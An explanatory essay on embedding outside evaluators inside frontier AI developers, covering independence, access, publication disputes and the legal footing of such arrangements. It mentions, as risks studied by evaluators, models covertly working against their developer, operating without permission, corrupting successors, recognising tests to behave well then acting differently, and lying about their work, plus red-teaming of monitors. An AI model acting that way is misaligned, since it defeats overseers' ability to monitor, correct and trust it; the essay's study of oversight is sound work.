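An evaluator can depend on AI companies for more than fees. METR, the nonprofit that ran the first embedded assessments, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it a lot of free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could slow METR's work by withdrawing this access, though that wouldn't bankrupt it.

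A developer can select the evaluating organization, the individual researchers or both. Screening researchers for security risks is reasonable, but a developer could also use screening to exclude its best-informed critic. Control over access matters because an evaluator who has to request each log reveals what they suspect, and the developer can refuse. An evaluator also needs to choose the methods, because rerunning only the developer's tests may confirm the scores without showing whether the tests measure anything useful.

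An evaluator can have deep access and little independence. Suppose a consulting firm can read every training record at a developer that provides half the firm's income. If the firm found a serious flaw, it would have a strong reason to describe it gently. A graduate student with an ordinary subscription depends on the developer for almost nothing and can publish a finding the next day, but never sees a training record.

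Kalkar and colleagues observe that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or invites one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

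Friendships are hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR has still bluntly criticized Anthropic's safety evidence. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and this objection is harder to answer.

### From pilots to promises

Embedding began on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach of Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly read the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

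In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

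Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than what the two chief executives had promised, because a company could apparently keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who never works inside the company.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting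 firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
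| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models (some unreleased), training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal activity |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and, in a second assessment, OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records from that run |
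| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs |

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and expects to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment. METR can set its own priorities, but only for one training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to.

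Goodfire has deep access but acts less as an outside check. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, but also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which counts in favor of its independence.

These pilots give outsiders less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than what he had pledged. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may be keeping its promise under the White House Accord but thinks it hasn't kept Altman's. That seems right for now, though the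 pilots could lead to access closer to what he promised.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

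Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take them to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic has also cited security as a reason for secrecy.

These are reasonable concerns, but both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer may be less willing to mention a problem with a company observer in the room. A ban on working at two companies would be difficult for METR, which lists fewer than 30 technical staff and already has six at Anthropic. If the ban covered whole organizations, METR couldn't work inside OpenAI while it was working inside Anthropic.

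Another source told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the company considers crucial intellectual property. For example, the way a developer rewards a model during training is commercially valuable, but it is also one of the first things to examine to find out whether training taught the model to deceive people.

An open letter published on September 18 had already proposed terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions:

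- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company hosts several organizations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
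- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after publishing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which benefit from generous terms. But anyone relying on an evaluator's report would want most of the same conditions.

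Anthropic's announced terms for METR come fairly close to the Forum's on publication. Сизов reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but can't reveal what Anthropic removed. It is harder to tell whether Accenture meets the Forum's first condition. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as Anthropic's partner in setting up an evaluation practice, and a consulting firm may well want other work from the same company.

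OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives the evaluator less freedom. Transluce has editorial control of its report and accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. However, OpenAI approves the individual researchers and decides on any requests for further access. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator can learn that an ordinary customer can't.

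Transluce has some protection. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers won't be the only people who know what the public version leaves out. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

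Another clause bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. If it found that an internal model regularly lies about its work while a similar model on sale doesn't, its public report could discuss only the model on sale. The release date matters here because of the contract, since no law requires this distinction. Under the same clause, an evaluator in the running example might have to withhold anything it found during the two months of internal use, and might never be able to publish it if the developer canceled the release.

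According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a log. This limit is reasonable because casual remarks are often wrong, but a remark can also be the only evidence of a problem. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

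### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The models included one that Anthropic used only internally. The three METR researchers had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new terms, so they didn't have employee-like access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

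Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of that version could therefore have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring. Because of the review, they now know this, but they still can't examine the examples themselves.

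Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic, although a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

METR had much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

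METR published its full review when it had seen one document, but had to withhold most of its best evidence when it had seen far more. Two cases don't establish a rule, but the tension is likely to recur because a company that shares more secrets has more to protect. For the later assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced on October 15, so those terms don't seem to have governed this assessment.

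METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. If this is the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's own policy, crossing it would require a full outside review, but METR's public disagreement with Anthropic doesn't trigger that review.

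### Testing throughout a model's life

Outside tests used to come in the last few weeks before launch, but an embedded team doesn't have to wait for the company to lend it the model. In the running example, the team could examine the training before the three weeks began, watch what the model did for engineers over the next two months, and stay after launch. If a bad tendency appeared in training and later reached customers, the same people could trace it through every stage.

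In February and March, METR assessed four companies rather than individual models. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, no longer tied to release dates. The state laws' exclusion for evaluation has no time limit, so it can cover an embedded team that stays for years.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest case for this change. It argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a misaligned model could start operating without permission inside the company, or corrupt its successor, long before launch. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't check just by querying the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert.

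Apollo's other main reason is that models can recognize tests. A deceptive model that knows it is being tested could behave well and then act differently once people rely on it. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

The arguments about internal use and company procedures are convincing, and the breach of Hugging Face supports both. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a test tied to its release would never have happened. Testing the finished model also wouldn't have revealed how OpenAI's staff had responded to warnings during training. The argument about test recognition supports deeper access to a model more than working at the company's offices, since a developer could provide some of that access remotely. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

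Evaluators working inside a company may still fail to understand a problem in time. OpenAI's own leaders missed the significance of the warnings before the breach, and an outsider with the same records might have too. A team with time to investigate and direct access to the board would have had a better chance of recognizing it.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a good reply to Apollo. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives reasons to take that point seriously. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass that test. Companies also rarely make standardized safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

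During METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic, greater access gave it more evidence to interpret but didn't settle what the evidence meant. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

Apollo's work at OpenAI partly addresses Cotra's complaint because it starts from specific claims, such as that models haven't tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. A single recorded attempt would refute this claim. Finding none would support it only to the extent that the records are complete and an attempt would have been noticeable, so Apollo will also assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

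Evaluators also disagree about how much evidence they should publish. Apollo Research has argued that an independent evaluator can read sensitive training records and report only the conclusion. This should work for checking whether a company ran a test it had promised, because most experts would reach the same answer from the same records. It works less well for questions on which experts could disagree after reading them, such as whether a model has hidden aims. Cotra warns that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

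Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked. These terms would address much of the criticism of the OpenAI pilots, though readers still could not check the most sensitive evidence.

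A company can be more willing to share such evidence when evaluators work on site, because it can control the computers they use and what they take away. But Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators could make it seem normal for developers to set the terms of evaluation, and could narrow its purpose to what developers need. A team inside OpenAI, for example, can't tell a hospital how well a model works with that hospital's patients and records.

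### What rests on contract and what rests on law

No American or EU law specifically requires a developer to host embedded evaluators. METR's access to Anthropic and its right to publish depend on an agreement between the two. OpenAI's agreements likewise set the length of each pilot, the choice of staff, the redactions and the procedure for disputes. The public isn't a party to these agreements and generally can't enforce them. If a company cut off access early, the evaluator might be able to sue for breach of contract, but a court would be more likely to award damages than to order the company to restore access.

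The chief executives' pledges and the White House Accord are also promises, not statutes. A company that falsely claimed to have embedded evaluators could violate the state laws against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Those laws help much less if a company announces that it has changed its mind. A developer could bind itself more firmly by putting the promise in the framework it publishes under California law.

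The law requires some less extensive outside scrutiny, such as yearly compliance audits in Illinois, and the EU's voluntary Code adds outside evaluations for companies that sign it. The European Commission has the nearest thing to a legal right to employee-level access, since it can demand access for its own evaluations under the AI Act.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank examiner's authority comes from a statute, so a bank can't remove an examiner over a bad report. Charnock and colleagues also cite the federal rule on nuclear plant inspections, which requires operators to give resident inspectors access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Amodei and Altman promised something close to this, but a plant operator can't withdraw the access.

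Embedded evaluators also lack some of the legal protection that employees have. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, so they probably don't protect a METR researcher working at Anthropic against retaliation by Anthropic. Federal trade secrets law gives narrower protection to anyone who tells a government official about a trade secret in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, and an evaluator who wanted to warn officials would then have to rely on the contract for protection.
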